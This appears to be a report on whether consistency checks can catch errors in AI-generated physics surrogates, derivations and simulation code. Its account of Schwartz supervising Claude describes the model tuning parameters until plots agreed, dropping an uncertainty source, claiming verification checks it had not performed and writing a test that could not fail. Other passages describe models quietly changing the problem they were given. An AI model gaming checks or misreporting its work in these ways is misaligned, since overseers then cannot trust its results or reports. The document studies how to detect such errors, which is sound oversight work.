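Sulskis and Ravi tracked a real physical quantity, Q, which is half the square of the field added up over all positions. They call it the physical energy. In their heat experiment, Q should fall as the temperature evens out. They trained each model on runs of 15 steps, then ran it for 200. They also tested models on Burgers' equation, the simple fluid model mentioned earlier.

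| Model | Heat: final Q (correct: 0.14) | Heat: error | Burgers: final Q (correct: 0.61) | Burgers: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field left unchanged | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| FNO | 41 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| FNO with an energy penalty | 25 | 6.8 | 67 | 11.9 |
| Much larger FNO | about 2,000 | 61 | 52 | 10.5 |
| GENERIC-FNO | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.36 |

*Q is relative to its starting value. Each result comes from a single run.*

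GENERIC-FNO was the only trained model in the table that stayed stable. But its heat prediction was barely better than leaving the field unchanged, because Q levelled off near 0.9 when it should have fallen to 0.14. Throughout the run, the model conserved its learned energy to machine precision, apart from a small error due to finite time steps.

Sulskis and Ravi traced the fault to a normalisation step inside the networks for E and S. This step rescales each field to a standard size, so the model's updates don't shrink as the temperature differences do. In a one-dimensional version, removing the step cut the error after ten steps from 0.081 to 0.002, and the model followed the fall in Q correctly for all 200 steps. Both versions have the same exact guarantee, so checking it could not have shown which was more accurate. The two-dimensional model could not learn without the normalisation,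 so they kept it.

The guarantee would be just as exact for a system the theory does not cover, such as one driven by an outside force. Sulskis and Ravi warn against treating it as evidence of physical validity, especially in safety-critical engineering.

A different balance would probably have exposed the fault without a reference solution. If ν is the rate at which heat spreads, the heat equation implies that

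dQ/dt = −ν∫|∇u|²

where ∇u is the temperature gradient. Q must therefore keep falling for as long as the temperature is uneven, and the size of the gradients determines how fast. A Q that levels off while the temperature still varies violates this balance.

### Small residuals and wrong solutions

A wrong solution can pass a residual check, because an equation usually has many solutions, some trivial. The check still seems harder to pass by accident than a conservation-law check, because it tests the whole equation at many points.

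Mathevon, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery*, illustrate this with the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces complex, chaotic patterns. They compare the true solution with a function that matches the starting and boundary conditions and is zero everywhere else. Zero satisfies the equation, so the residual is zero even though the pattern is missing. They acknowledge that the function is not a legitimate solution because it is discontinuous, but warn that a learning algorithm can still produce it.

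A simpler equation shows how the jump can go undetected. Suppose a quantity u starts at 1 and decays according to du/dt = −u. The correct solution is e^(−t). A false solution starts at 1, drops to zero before t = 0.01 and stays there. If a program calculates the residual at t = 0.01, 0.02 and so on, it finds zero every time, and the starting value is also correct. A balance over the first interval catches the error. Since u is never above 1, it can fall by at most 0.01 over that interval, but the false solution falls by 1.

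Small residuals can also cause large errors when an equation amplifies them. If du/dt = 5u and u starts at zero, the correct solution stays at zero. With a constant residual of 0.001, u reaches 4.4 by t = 2.

PINNs have made errors of the first kind. In 2021, Krishnapriyan and colleagues tested them on equations simple enough to solve exactly. One was the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β(∂u/∂x) = 0, which describes a wave moving at speed β without changing shape. For β above 10, the error was almost 100%. A constant also satisfies this equation, so a network can match the wave at the start, flatten it soon afterwards and still have a small residual nearly everywhere. On a problem that combined a reaction with diffusion, the error reached 93%.

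The networks were large enough to represent the right solutions, so Krishnapriyan and colleagues attributed the failures to the training. They reduced the errors by a factor of 10 to 100 either by raising β gradually during training or by predicting one short period at a time. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) reports that another method improved results on benchmark problems by several orders of magnitude.

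In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later found that higher numerical precision was an even simpler remedy, because rounding errors were making the usual training algorithm stop too early. Neural networks normally calculate with about 7 significant digits. With about 16, an ordinary PINN solved all four of the standard problems on which PINNs were known to fail. When Xu and colleagues switched a network that had failed on the convection problem to the higher precision and continued training, the loss fell only slightly further, but the error dropped steeply.

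This removes the best-known failures, but it also shows that a small loss is weak evidence of a correct solution. According to Xu and colleagues, even successful networks pass through a phase in which the loss is low and the solution is wrong. On the convection problem, an ordinary PINN had a loss of 0.013 and an average error of 69%, while a newer design had a loss of 0.0009 and an error of 3%. A loss tolerance of 0.005 would separate the two, but choosing it would require a case whose solution is already known. An overseer could instead continue the training at higher precision and see whether the solution changes.

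### The case for building laws in

Developers still have reason to build the laws in, because doing so can make a model more accurate. In Sulskis and Ravi's experiments with a second type of network, DeepONet, adding the GENERIC structure reduced the error after ten steps from 0.055 to 0.007 for heat and from 0.197 to 0.022 for convection. The advantage remained when both versions had the same number of parameters.

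Built-in structure can also help a model work outside its training conditions. Sulskis and Ravi trained models on a 64 × 64 grid and tested them on a 256 × 256 grid without retraining. GENERIC-FNO's error on the heat problem was 0.023, compared with 0.099 for the ordinary FNO. Yadav and colleagues trained their network on simulations up to time 300, and it remained fairly accurate up to time 2,000.

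GENERIC-FNO takes about 4.4 times as long as an ordinary FNO to make a prediction and 10 times as long for each training step. It was also less accurate on two-dimensional convection, with an error of 0.198 compared with 0.125. Yadav and colleagues' simple projection works only for quantities that are linear in the field, such as total mass, and someone has to know in advance which quantity the system conserves.

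The broadest evidence comes from Braun and colleagues, who reviewed 212 studies that used physics-informed methods to detect faults in machines or predict their remaining life. The studies, most of them on lithium-ion batteries or bearings, consistently reported more accurate predictions than conventional baselines, but Braun and colleagues found too little evidence for some of the other claimed benefits. The review covers soft constraints and physics-based training data as well as hard constraints, so it does not show that hard constraints are best.

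Roohi argues that built-in constraints should still be the default, at least for surrogates of very thin gases, and that developers should stop relying mainly on penalties. In these surrogates, a violation can crash a solver or produce a plausible but wrong result. Cook (2026), in *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics*, argues more generally that processes with different conservation laws can generate the same data, so even an accurate surrogate seldom obeys the right laws automatically. Cook adds that training data are scarce and that a surrogate that ignores known physics wastes information.

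These are good reasons to impose a law when the developer is sure that it applies. The overseer can no longer use that law as a check, but the check was already weak for surrogates whose large errors don't violate the law, such as the weather models in the previous section.

### Testing what was not imposed

The overseer first has to know which properties the developer imposed. Roohi recommends that every paper label each physical property as hard, soft or checked afterwards, and publish the measured violations for each. The labels should also cover properties that come with the architecture. For example, Yadav and colleagues' network applies the same filters at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output in nearly the same way. An overseer who tested that symmetry would learn little about whether the network had learned the physics.

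The better tests measure how the regions of A and B grow. Theory predicts that the typical size of a region increases as the cube root of time, so it should double between time 250 and time 2,000. Neither the projection nor the training loss imposes this growth law. A simulator that returned its input unchanged would pass the composition check but fail the growth test. The network followed the law closely, although the regions grew slightly too slowly at late times in the 35:65 mixture.

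Sulskis and Ravi devised a test based on Q, which their model does not control directly. The test measures whether each update makes the field smaller, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score should be zero for convection, which only moves the field, and positive for heat. The two-dimensional model fit this pattern, scoring about −0.01 for convection and 0.31 for heat. But the same design kept far too much of Q in the 200-step heat run, so the overseer also has to check how much Q falls.

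Mathevon and colleagues suggest similar tests for equations that software has learned from data. If the true process is reversible, running the equation forwards and then backwards should recover the starting state. The solution should also converge as the grid is refined. A reader can reject some learned equations without running a simulation. One of their examples closely resembles the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation but has an extra term, x times u, which makes the pattern depend on position. The laser-textured surfaces it is supposed to describe show no such dependence.

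A property can also be too easy to reproduce to make a good test, even if no one built it into the model. In a thin gas inside a box with one moving wall, heat can flow from cold to hot, and some researchers have treated reproducing this effect as proof that a model has captured the motion of the molecules. Roohi describes models that reproduce the effect but get the finer statistics of molecular speeds wrong. An overseer should try such a test on models with known faults before relying on it.

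## Can consistency checks find errors in theoretical derivations?

Consistency checks can find errors that a language model misses when it rereads its own theoretical derivation. They are much less likely to catch a result that is correct for a different problem, because such a result is usually consistent too. Such mistakes account for a good part of the few errors that strong models still make.

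### Why theorists rely on them

An experiment can often settle whether a derivation in physics is right, and a proof can do the same in mathematics. But Yu (2026) points out in *DualityCert* that string theory and the more formal parts of quantum field theory, the framework behind particle physics, typically lack experimental data, and that many of their central results do not follow from a fixed set of axioms. Theorists in these fields therefore judge a proposal mainly by whether it is consistent.

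Matching conditions are another consistency check, besides limiting cases and symmetries. If two theories are supposed to describe the same physics, certain quantities must be the same in both.

### A wrong formula with the right limits

An object of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At everyday speeds this must reduce to ½mv². As v approaches c, the kinetic energy must approach pc, where p = γmv is the momentum.

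| Formula | Low-speed limit | High-speed limit | Energy at v = 0.6c |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½mv² | pass | fail | 0.180 mc² |
| ½γmv² | pass | fail (half the right value) | 0.225 mc² |
| ½(2γ − 1)mv² | pass | pass | 0.270 mc² |
| (γ − 1)mc², correct | pass | pass | 0.250 mc² |

As a formula for relativistic kinetic energy, ½(2γ − 1)mv² has no basis in physics, but it has the right units and the correct limits at low speed and near the speed of light. At 0.6c, its result is 8% too high.

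A symmetry check reveals that the formula is wrong. Relativity requires that (K + mc²)² = p²c² + m²c⁴ at every speed, where K is the kinetic energy. At 0.6c, the wrong formula gives 1.61 m²c⁴ on the left side, but the right side is 1.56 m²c⁴. This check is stronger than checking the limits because it also applies between them. The two-Higgs-doublet error also lay outside the simple cases that people usually try.

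### Supervising Claude through a calculation

In March 2026 Anthropic published an account by Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, of supervising its model Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. The work took two weeks in December 2025. Schwartz gave Claude only text prompts. He never edited its files or pasted in his own calculations, but he allowed himself to paste in work by other language models. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, and estimated that it would have taken three to five months without AI.

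The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. Its predicted distribution has a kink where the usual approximations break down, and the task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz first asked the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 draw up a plan of 102 tasks. In three days, Claude completed 65 of them and wrote a 20-page draft with plots that matched expectations.

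The match was misleading because Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. In a later plot with an uncertainty band, it dropped one source of uncertainty because the variations seemed too large, then smoothed the curve. Agreement with a simulation is normally good evidence, but not when whoever is doing the calculation can adjust it until it agrees.

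The most serious error was in the paper's central formula, which splits the prediction into factors for the initial collision, the jets of particles that emerge from it and the low-energy radiation around them. Claude had carried something over from a different physical system without adapting it, and all the later results depended on the formula. Claude did not find the error. Schwartz also missed it at first, because the formula looked natural, and then needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Claude corrected the formula after a two-sentence prompt told it which part to derive again.

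Claude also did not identify which checks to run. Schwartz had to name the field's standard checks, and each exposed bugs in the equations or the code. By then, Claude had stopped finding mistakes when he asked it to look again. Claude ran each check in about five minutes once he named it. Schwartz estimates that a student who did not know how to do it might need two weeks.

One of these checks was renormalisation-group invariance. The calculation uses an arbitrary energy scale, μ, to separate the factors, and the final prediction must not depend on it. In a simple example, one factor contributes log(Q/μ) and another log(μ/k), where Q and k are physical energies. The sum is log(Q/k), so μ drops out. If a model doubles one of the terms by mistake, μ stays in the answer and the check fails. Another standard check is the fixed-order limit, in which the physicist expands the result in powers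 of the force's strength and compares the first terms with an established calculation.

The scale check can't detect a wrong constant. If the first term were log(4πQ/μ), μ would still drop out. Schwartz ran into such a constant when he had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations. He regarded agreement among all three models as a good sign, but he found a few cases where all three had missed terms. None of them seemed able to apply the standard procedure for removing infinities correctly, and they could not resolve a stray log(4π). The models probably learned from many of the same textbooks and papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent checks would be.

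Claude also reported checks it had not really done. When Schwartz asked it to verify that its formulas expanded correctly, it repeatedly wrote documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. In one, it justified the coefficients by saying they had been constructed to satisfy the consistency condition, but a condition used to choose coefficients can't also test them.

Another test was bound to pass. Claude's code calculated the improved prediction by multiplying an existing approximate result by a correction factor. The test checked that the code returned the existing result when the factor was 1, and it did. But any formula of that form would pass, and this one had the wrong physics. A conservation check has the same weakness when it is applied to a model that cannot violate the conservation law.

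In another case, Claude asserted that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy. A proper derivation showed that the change depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane of the collision. Both versions give no change when there is no radiation, so checking that obvious limit could not have revealed the error.

Schwartz took responsibility for the final paper, which contains a new factorisation theorem, and says that many cross-checks confirm its main plot. His account covers one project and a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and he did not count how many errors each check caught or missed. His account is still good evidence that standard checks find errors after a model has stopped finding any. However, an expert had to choose the checks, and found the worst error when reviewing the draft.

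### Checking a claimed duality

Yu's program, DualityCert, automatically runs such checks on claims of Seiberg duality, the proposal that certain pairs of different theories become indistinguishable at low energies. The original evidence for the duality was a set of consistency checks, and Yu knows of no proof assistant that can express it formally.

The program takes two theories, each written as a list of forces, matter fields and interactions. Every field has an R-charge, a number that describes how it behaves under one of the theory's symmetries. The program then tests four families of conditions:

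- Certain sums over the particles, called anomalies, must cancel within each theory, and others must match between the two.
- Every interaction must be compatible with the forces, and the R-charges of the fields in it must add up to 2.
- The central charge, a rough measure of how much a theory contains, must be the same in both.
- Both theories must have the same number of simple combinations of fields, up to a certain length.

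One of the anomaly sums is

Tr R³ = Σ(N² − 1) + Σ d(R − 1)³

The first sum runs over the forces. An SU(N) force has N² − 1 carriers, and each carrier's partner particle adds 1. The second sum runs over the matter fields. For each field, the program adds d(R − 1)³, where R is the field's R-charge and d is its number of components. The total does not change as the energy falls, so two theories that become the same at low energies must have the same total.

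For example, in a small case of Seiberg's original duality, one theory has an SU(3) force and five types of quark. The other has an SU(2) force, five types of quark and 25 extra particles called mesons.

| Contribution | SU(3) theory | SU(2) theory |
|---|---|---|
| Partners of the force carriers | 8 × 1³ = 8 | 3 × 1³ = 3 |
| Quarks and antiquarks | 30 × (−0.6)³ = −6.48 | 20 × (−0.4)³ = −1.28 |
| Mesons | none | 25 × (−0.2)³ = −0.20 |
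| Total | 1.52 | 1.52 |

This agreement is hard to get by accident. If a model left out the mesons, the second total would be 1.72 and the check would fail. But the sum does not involve the interactions, so the total would still be 1.52 if a model deleted an interaction or reversed its sign.

The four families overlap. The central charge is (3/32)(3 Tr R³ − Tr R), where Tr R is the same sum without the cubes. The program already compares both sums between the theories, so any pair that passes the anomaly comparison must also have matching central charges, and checking them adds no further evidence.

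The program issues a certificate if at least one condition passes and none fails. A certificate means only that the program found no inconsistency among the conditions it tested, and Yu states explicitly that it does not prove the duality. The program lists 23 conditions, but on a typical correct pair it returns a pass or fail for only 11 and records the other 12 as not applicable, not implemented or unknown.

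A failed check is not always conclusive either. The program usually measures a combination by the number of fields in it, and this number can differ between two dual theories because a single meson in one corresponds to a pair of quarks in the other. Yu therefore describes the comparison as a proxy rather than a strict physical requirement.

To test language models, Yu took pairs that the program had certified and broke one theory in each. This produced 145 broken claims: 52 with altered R-charges, 42 with a force of the wrong size, 38 with a missing interaction and 13 with a reversed sign. The model had to return a complete repaired theory. The program rejected exact copies of the pair's unbroken theory, since any theory matches itself.

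| Procedure | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 8.3% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Up to five attempts, told only that the last one failed | 16.6% | 14.0% | 23.2% |
| Up to five attempts, told which conditions failed | 14.7% | 22.8% | 26.0% |
| Up to five attempts, told how many conditions failed but not which | 14.7% | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Up to eleven independent attempts | 41.8% | 17.0% | 54.0% |

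*Share of broken claims repaired, over three runs.*

Allowing retries raised the success rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-Chat and 7.1 points for Qwen-Plus. More detailed feedback, which named the failed conditions, gave Qwen-Plus another 8.7 points but had no detectable effect on DeepSeek-Chat or MiniMax-M2.5. Those two models did far better with eleven fresh attempts, but the comparison is not quite fair because a malformed answer ended the five-attempt procedures, while the eleven-attempt procedure moved on to the next try.

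Success here means passing the program's final check, so these figures do not show how many of the repaired theories were true duals. Yu made the final check harder to game for 111 of the 145 claims. For these, the program compared combinations of up to three fields while the model was working and up to five at the end, so the model could not simply adjust its answer until it passed the test that would decide the result. For the other 34 claims, the two checks were the same.

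The study does not measure the program's detection rate, because Yu kept a broken claim only if the program rejected it and discarded 52 candidates on which the program gave an unexpected verdict. Some of those may have contained errors that the program cannot detect, and others may have been harmless changes. When claims contained two errors instead of one, DeepSeek-Chat repaired at most 7% of them under any procedure. None of the three models is among the strongest now available.

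### The errors of stronger models

The strongest models rarely fail on well-posed problems in quantum field theory. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* tested 39 models on 75 problems of graduate to early research level. Twelve models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1-Sol solved all 75. Claude Opus 5 then sorted the wrong answers by cause:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Higher-scoring half of the models | Other models |
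|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics or method | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Slip in the calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Familiar result in place of the one required | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Instructions not followed | 31.5% | 20.8% |

The top twelve models made at most three errors each, so most of the errors in the middle column come from weaker models in the higher-scoring half. The largest group of errors in that column includes answers that had the right physics but were not in the required box, which a format check would catch.

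Some of the other errors would fail a check on a simple case. One question asked for a formula for D, which indicates how strongly the contribution of a particle diagram grows at high momentum. In the theory concerned, electron-like particles interact through a massive force carrier in d dimensions. GPT-5.6-Luna answered

D = d + (d − 1)V − dA − (d − 1)E/2

where V is the number of points at which particles interact, and A and E are the numbers of force carriers and electron-like particles that enter or leave the diagram.

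The simplest diagram has V = 1, A = 1 and E = 2, and the formula correctly gives D = 0. A second test is two electron-like particles exchanging one force carrier, with V = 2, A = 0 and E = 4. This diagram has no loops, so there is no momentum to integrate over and D should again be zero, but the formula gives d. The model had miscounted the force carriers inside the diagram. The first test didn't reveal the error because the simplest diagram has no internal force carriers.

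A limit check would not have caught GPT-5.6-Terra's error on another problem. The model had to find the strength of an interaction that remains when the Higgs particle is too heavy to appear directly. It answered 2g m_A/m_h, where g is a coupling constant, m_A is the mass of the force carrier and m_h is the mass of the Higgs. It had used the wrong normalisation for the Higgs field, so its coefficient was 2 instead of √2. Both versions go to zero as the Higgs becomes infinitely heavy, as they should.

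Errors are hardest to catch when a model substitutes a familiar result for the one requested. In one problem, Kimi-K3 had to find the conserved charge for a given symmetry transformation. It derived the right answer, then multiplied it by the coupling constant e because textbooks usually define electric charge that way. The new expression is still conserved, because e is constant, and its units are still right, because e is a pure number in the units that particle physicists use. A check based on the textbook charge would have accepted Kimi-K3's answer and rejected the correct one.

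Claude made a similar mistake in Schwartz's project when it took a formula from one system and used it in another where it did not apply. General consistency conditions are poorly suited to catching such errors because the borrowed result has usually already met them in its original setting.

A metamorphic relation might work better. Doubling the transformation in Kimi-K3's problem must double the charge, so a model that always converts its answer to the textbook definition would give the same charge both times and fail. But the tester has to guess which feature of the problem the model is likely to ignore.

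A model can also reach the right answer through a derivation that does not support it. Across the 39 models, an average of 7.2% of correct answers had this problem, although several of the strongest models had almost none. The figure is rough because Claude Opus 5 made these judgments and agreed with human experts on only 73% of a sample of 60.

In one case, Opus 4.6 had to find the central charge of a pair of fields that depend on a parameter λ. The last line of its calculation simplifies to a central charge of 2 for every λ. It then wrote "careful sign tracking" and gave the correct formula, −12λ² + 12λ − 2, without showing where it came from. The final answer would pass any consistency check, but the last line of the calculation would fail a check against the known values, which are 1 when λ = ½ and −26 when λ = 2.

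### Laws that nobody stated

A model can also assume a conservation law that does not apply to the problem. Pan, Berg and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 research-level problems about the collective behaviour of particles in materials for *CMT-Benchmark*. The best of the 17 models tested, GPT-5, solved 30%. Those scores are now out of date, but the errors are still useful to study.

One problem described electrons on a small grid and listed three symmetries: translation, quarter-turn rotation and time reversal. The model had to count the separate groups of states that these symmetries produce, and the problem ruled out any others. Gemini 2.5 Pro still assumed that the number of electrons stays constant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the weaker assumption that the number stays even or stays odd. Pan and colleagues concluded that models tend to turn a hard problem into a more standard one by changing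 its assumptions.

Whoever writes an invariant check can wrongly assume that a quantity is conserved. For example, many standard descriptions of superconductors do not conserve electron number, so a check that required its conservation would reject correct work that uses them.

Language models also applied symmetries that the problem had removed. In a simple model of a magnet, each spin points up or down, and the two directions are equivalent when there is no outside field. Pan and colleagues added a field that favours one direction, which removes the symmetry. Some language models still predicted a transition that breaks this symmetry. The error is easy to detect by reversing every spin and recalculating the energy, because a change in energy shows that the symmetry is absent.

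Pan and colleagues report that wrong answers sometimes violated fundamental symmetries or scaled with size in unphysical ways. Automatic checks could presumably catch those answers, but Pan and colleagues do not report how many there were.

A model can solve the wrong problem even when software does the algebra correctly. Hell and Thiele (2026), in *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, connected Claude Opus 4.6 to the algebra program Maple and gave it nine problems about small ripples in spacetime under modified theories of gravity. Three specified a flat background, meaning spacetime without expansion. In one run, Claude solved such a problem correctly, judged the result too trivial, and then solved it for curved spacetime instead. In other runs, it took "flat" to mean an expanding universe whose space is flat.

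A limit check would give little protection here. A correct result for an expanding universe should reduce to the flat-spacetime result when the expansion stops, so it would pass the check even though it answers a different question. Clearer instructions worked better. After Hell and Thiele revised their worked examples and added a sentence defining "flat background", Claude solved all three of these problems, and its total rose from five of the nine to seven.

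### A formula that GPT-5.2 conjectured

Consistency checks can also support a new result that a model has guessed. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), a team that included OpenAI staff, describe such a case in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, and an amplitude is a number from which physicists calculate the probability that one set of particles will collide and produce another set. The paper concerns amplitudes in which all but one of the gluons spin in the same direction relative to their motion. Physicists had often presumed that these amplitudes are zero in the simplest approximation, which leaves out diagrams with loops.

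The usual argument describes the spin of each of the n gluons by a vector. For typical momenta, one can choose these vectors to be perpendicular to one another. Each vector must then pair with a momentum, but the calculation has at most n − 2 momenta, so the amplitude vanishes. Guevara and colleagues noticed that this choice is impossible when the momenta line up in a certain way, because it would require division by zero. The alignment cannot occur in ordinary spacetime with real momenta, but it can in a spacetime with two time dimensions, which theorists often use for such calculations. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) applies the same reasoning to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity.

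The researchers derived a relation that gives each amplitude in terms of those with fewer gluons, and used it to work out the amplitudes for three to six gluons. The expression for six gluons has 32 terms, but when one gluon decays into all the others, the expressions simplify to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured that in this case the amplitude for any number of gluons n is a product of n − 2 factors, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. An internal OpenAI model then proved the conjecture.

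Guessing a formula and testing it afterwards is an old practice in this field. *One-Loop N Gluon Amplitudes with Maximal Helicity Violation via Collinear Limits* recounts that Parke and Taylor conjectured their formula for a different set of gluon amplitudes, and that Berends and Giele later proved it. The paper also proposes its own conjecture, based on what must happen when two gluons become parallel.

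Guevara and colleagues tested the new formula against several conditions that it does not obviously satisfy. One is Weinberg's soft theorem, a limit check. As the energy of one gluon falls to zero, the amplitude for n gluons must become the amplitude for n − 1 multiplied by a known factor. This is easy to see when the last gluon is the one losing energy, because the last factor in the product is the one the theorem requires and the remaining factors are the formula for n − 1. Other conditions relate amplitudes with the gluons in different orders. For example, moving the first gluon to the end of the list must leave the amplitude unchanged, and certain sums over different orders must be zero.

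An amplitude of zero for every number of gluons satisfies all of these conditions, so on their own they could not have exposed the old assumption. Doubling the formula for every n would also satisfy them. The conditions rule out these alternatives only when combined with a known value, such as the non-zero three-gluon amplitude. The soft theorem then forces some of the four-gluon amplitudes to be non-zero as well, and so on for larger numbers of gluons. The proof derives the formula without these conditions, using the relation that generates all the amplitudes, which is equivalent to adding up every diagram. The researchers also checked the solution by hand with the same relation.

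## Can checks tell whether simulation code solves the intended problem?

Checks can tell whether simulation code solves the intended problem, but only if they use a description of that problem. Checks of conservation laws and symmetries alone often miss code that solves the wrong problem, just as they miss derivations that answer a different question. A more direct check compares the equations in the code with the intended equations, but someone has to write down the intended equations correctly.

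### A missing source

Suppose a model has to simulate a chemical that spreads through a sealed box of water while a dissolving tablet adds more of it. The concentration c obeys

∂c/∂t = D∇²c + s

where D sets how fast the chemical spreads and s is the rate at which the tablet adds it at each point. The box starts with 100 grams of dissolved chemical and the tablet adds 2 grams per minute, so after ten minutes the water should contain 120 grams.

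If the model leaves out s, the code still runs and produces a smooth, plausible picture of a chemical spreading out. The total mass stays at 100 grams, so, as with the open tank, the wrong result passes a test for constant mass that the correct result would fail.

A full balance catches the missing source only if the tester takes the production rate from the task. The balance is then 20 grams short, and the code fails. A tester who takes the rate from the code will find no source, enter zero and pass the code.

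Even the right balance can miss that the code puts the tablet in the wrong corner, because the total still reaches 120 grams. A balance over one half of the box would expose this error, but the tester has to know which half should contain the tablet.

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. Vogel, Druskat and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science*, phrase verification as "Am I building the product right" and validation as "Am I building the right product". The code without the tablet may solve plain diffusion correctly, in which case it passes verification but fails validation.

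Vogel and colleagues point out that when a material's calculated properties differ from those of similar materials, the material may be a real discovery, the scientist may have chosen an unsuitable method, or the code may have a bug. They suggest using statistics to flag such outliers and having a person decide which explanation fits each one. This would not catch the error in the box example, because the wrong result looks normal.

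### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing runs a program twice and compares the results, so it doesn't require a known answer for either run. Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2020), in *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application*, write the condition as

f(g(x)) = h(f(x))

Here f is the program, x is its input, g is a change to the input, and h is the change that should follow in the output.

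For example, a round steel rod, 1 metre long and 2 centimetres thick, stands upright and is fixed at the bottom. Steel is roughly isotropic, meaning equally stiff in every direction. If pushing the top east with a force of 10 newtons moves it about 2.1 millimetres east, pushing it north with the same force must move it about 2.1 millimetres north. Here, g rotates the force by 90° and h rotates the displacement by the same angle. The test catches code that confuses the two directions or makes the rod bend more easily one way than the other.

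It doesn't catch a wrong stiffness. The displacement is

δ = FL³/(3EI)

where F is the force, L the length, E the stiffness of the steel, and I a number that depends on the rod's cross-section. If the model uses half the correct E, the top moves 4.2 millimetres east in the first run and 4.2 millimetres north in the second, so the code passes. It also passes if we double the force and check that the displacement doubles, or double the length and check that it grows eightfold.

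Changing the stiffness reveals some errors. If the code ignores the input stiffness and always uses a built-in value, doubling the input stiffness leaves the displacement unchanged when it should halve. But if the code reads the stiffness and converts it using the wrong constant factor, the displacement still halves, so the tester needs one known displacement to find the error.

A metamorphic relation can also fail to detect that the code omits the tablet. Doubling the source should double the mass that it adds. Code without a source passes this check because it adds zero mass both times, and zero is twice zero.

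The tester's choice of relations matters a great deal. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (Hiremath, Claus and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a known bug. A program calculates the kinetic energy of the sea surface from the height of the water on a grid of 10 by 20 points. The grid should wrap around, so that the last column is next to the first, but one version of the program doesn't connect them.

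The faulty version passed when the researchers reversed either axis, swapped the two axes, or rescaled the water height and both axes together. It failed only when they shifted the data cyclically along an axis, which moves different values to the edge where the bug is. Without the shift tests, the code would have passed every check despite the bug.

Hiremath and colleagues propose that software search for changes to the input that leave a program's output the same, to save experts the work of finding such relations. The risk is that these relations describe the program, including its bugs. A search that used only the faulty version would not find the cyclic shifts, because that version violates them. Relations found this way are safer for comparing two versions of a program, which is one of the uses the researchers intend.

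### How many faults metamorphic relations catch

Detection rates vary widely across published experiments. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 small programs, including a simulation of heat conduction, a random sampler and a neural-network surrogate. Three language models wrote 292 faulty versions of these programs. The faults included breaking a conservation law and replacing an accurate numerical method with a cruder one.

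Relations aimed at the same kind of property as the fault caught 27.5% of faults on average, and other relations caught 6.1%. If we apply these rates to the earlier example, where 70% of answers are correct before the check, a pass raises confidence to 76% for the first group of relations and 71% for the second. The difference between the two groups was smaller than the large effect Li and colleagues had set as their target in advance.

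Older experiments got much better results. *Systematic Testing of Genetic Algorithms* (2018) covers two implementations of a search method that improves candidate solutions through random variation and selection. Metamorphic relations caught 81% of planted faults in one and 66% in the other, while conventional unit tests caught 33% and 44%. Two of the relations failed too often on correct code, and after the researchers modified them, the detection rates were 72% and 79%.

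In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) had students write metamorphic relations for five Java programs after a little training. A few diverse relations caught about as many faults as a direct comparison with the correct output. The researchers deliberately chose programs with standard algorithms that the students already understood. The algorithms in a research simulation are seldom this familiar to the person testing it.

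Differences in the kind of fault probably explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues used a tool that makes small mechanical edits, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. When Li and colleagues ran a similar tool on their 12 programs, it made 1,250 edits, but only 15 of their 292 faults matched any of these edits. Language models can make mistakes that change a method or setting and leave the code tidy, so the lower rates may better indicate how well metamorphic relations would work on model-written code. However, Li and colleagues asked for faults on purpose, and a model's accidental mistakes may differ from those.

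### Reading the equations out of the code

With some simulation software, a checker can read the equations directly from the code. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, do this for MOOSE, an open-source platform that engineers use to simulate heat, stress, flow and other processes. A MOOSE user writes an input file that lists ready-made components. Each component of one type, called a kernel, adds a fixed term to the equation. For the box with the tablet, the comparison would look like this:

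| Intended term | Kernel that adds it | In the faulty file? |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time, ∂c/∂t | TimeDerivative | Yes |
| Spreading, D∇²c | MatDiffusion | Yes |
| Tablet, s | BodyForce | No |

The checker looks up every kernel in a table and lists the terms in the file. Several kernels can add the same kind of term, so the table gives those kernels a common name, which prevents false alarms when the model uses a different but equivalent one. The checker also records the boundary conditions, the starting values, the coefficients it can read, and whether the simulation changes over time. It then compares this list with one for the intended problem, without running the simulation or using a language model to judge the code.

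The result is a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − (weight of the failed items) / (weight of all items)

Song and colleagues chose the weights by judging how much each error matters. A missing time derivative has a weight of 4, a wrong main term 3, the wrong type of boundary condition 2, a wrong value 1, and a missing source 0.7.

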